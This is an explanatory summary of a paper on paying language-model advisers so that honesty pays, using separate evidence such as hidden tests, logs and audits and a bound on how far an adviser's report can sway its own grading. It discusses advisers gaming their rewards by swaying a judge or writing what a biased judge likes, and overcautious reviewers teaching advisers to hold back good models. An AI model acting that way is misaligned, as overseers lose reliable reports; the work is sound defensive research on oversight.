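*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes a way to pay language-model advisers. In its example, AI agents compete to move a company's software to a new system, and each submits a plan with forecasts. If one model read the plans, chose an agent, judged the result and set the payment, the winning agent's own claims might bias its judgement. The company therefore uses every plan to choose an agent, but bases that agent's payment on separate evidence, such as hidden tests, activity logs and later audits.

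Della Penna works out how much influence such a scheme can tolerate. Suppose honest advice earns an adviser at least 0.2 more on average than any dishonest alternative when it has no influence on its mark. Suppose also that it stands to gain up to 0.05 from one of the decisions, and that payments vary by at most 1 depending on the mark. Honesty still pays if

0.2 > 0.05 + 2 × leakage,

where leakage measures how far the adviser's own report can shift the probabilities of the possible marks. The adviser may therefore shift them by less than 0.075. The factor of 2 covers two kinds of distortion, swaying the judge directly and writing what a biased judge likes to read.

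Doubling all the payments raises the permitted leakage from 0.075 to 0.0875, and no increase in payments can raise it above 0.1. Larger rewards can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, which for a career-minded adviser would include the safety of a hold, but they can't make up for a judge that the adviser can sway, because they also increase what the adviser gains by swaying it. The company can reduce the leakage by choosing some payments at random and basing them on a source that the adviser can't influence.

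The proposal also applies when a company uses many copies of one reviewer. If the company scores each adviser by its agreement with a collective verdict that includes its own report, the reward for honesty shrinks exponentially as the company adds advisers with overlapping information. The reward stays constant if the verdict used to score each adviser excludes that adviser's report.

The separation protects the effects of whatever score the developer has chosen. It doesn't itself set a cutoff, make stated confidence accurate, or determine what a "hold" should be scored against. The developer could use other reviewers' opinions, but if those reviewers are also too cautious, the adviser will learn to recommend holding back the same good models.
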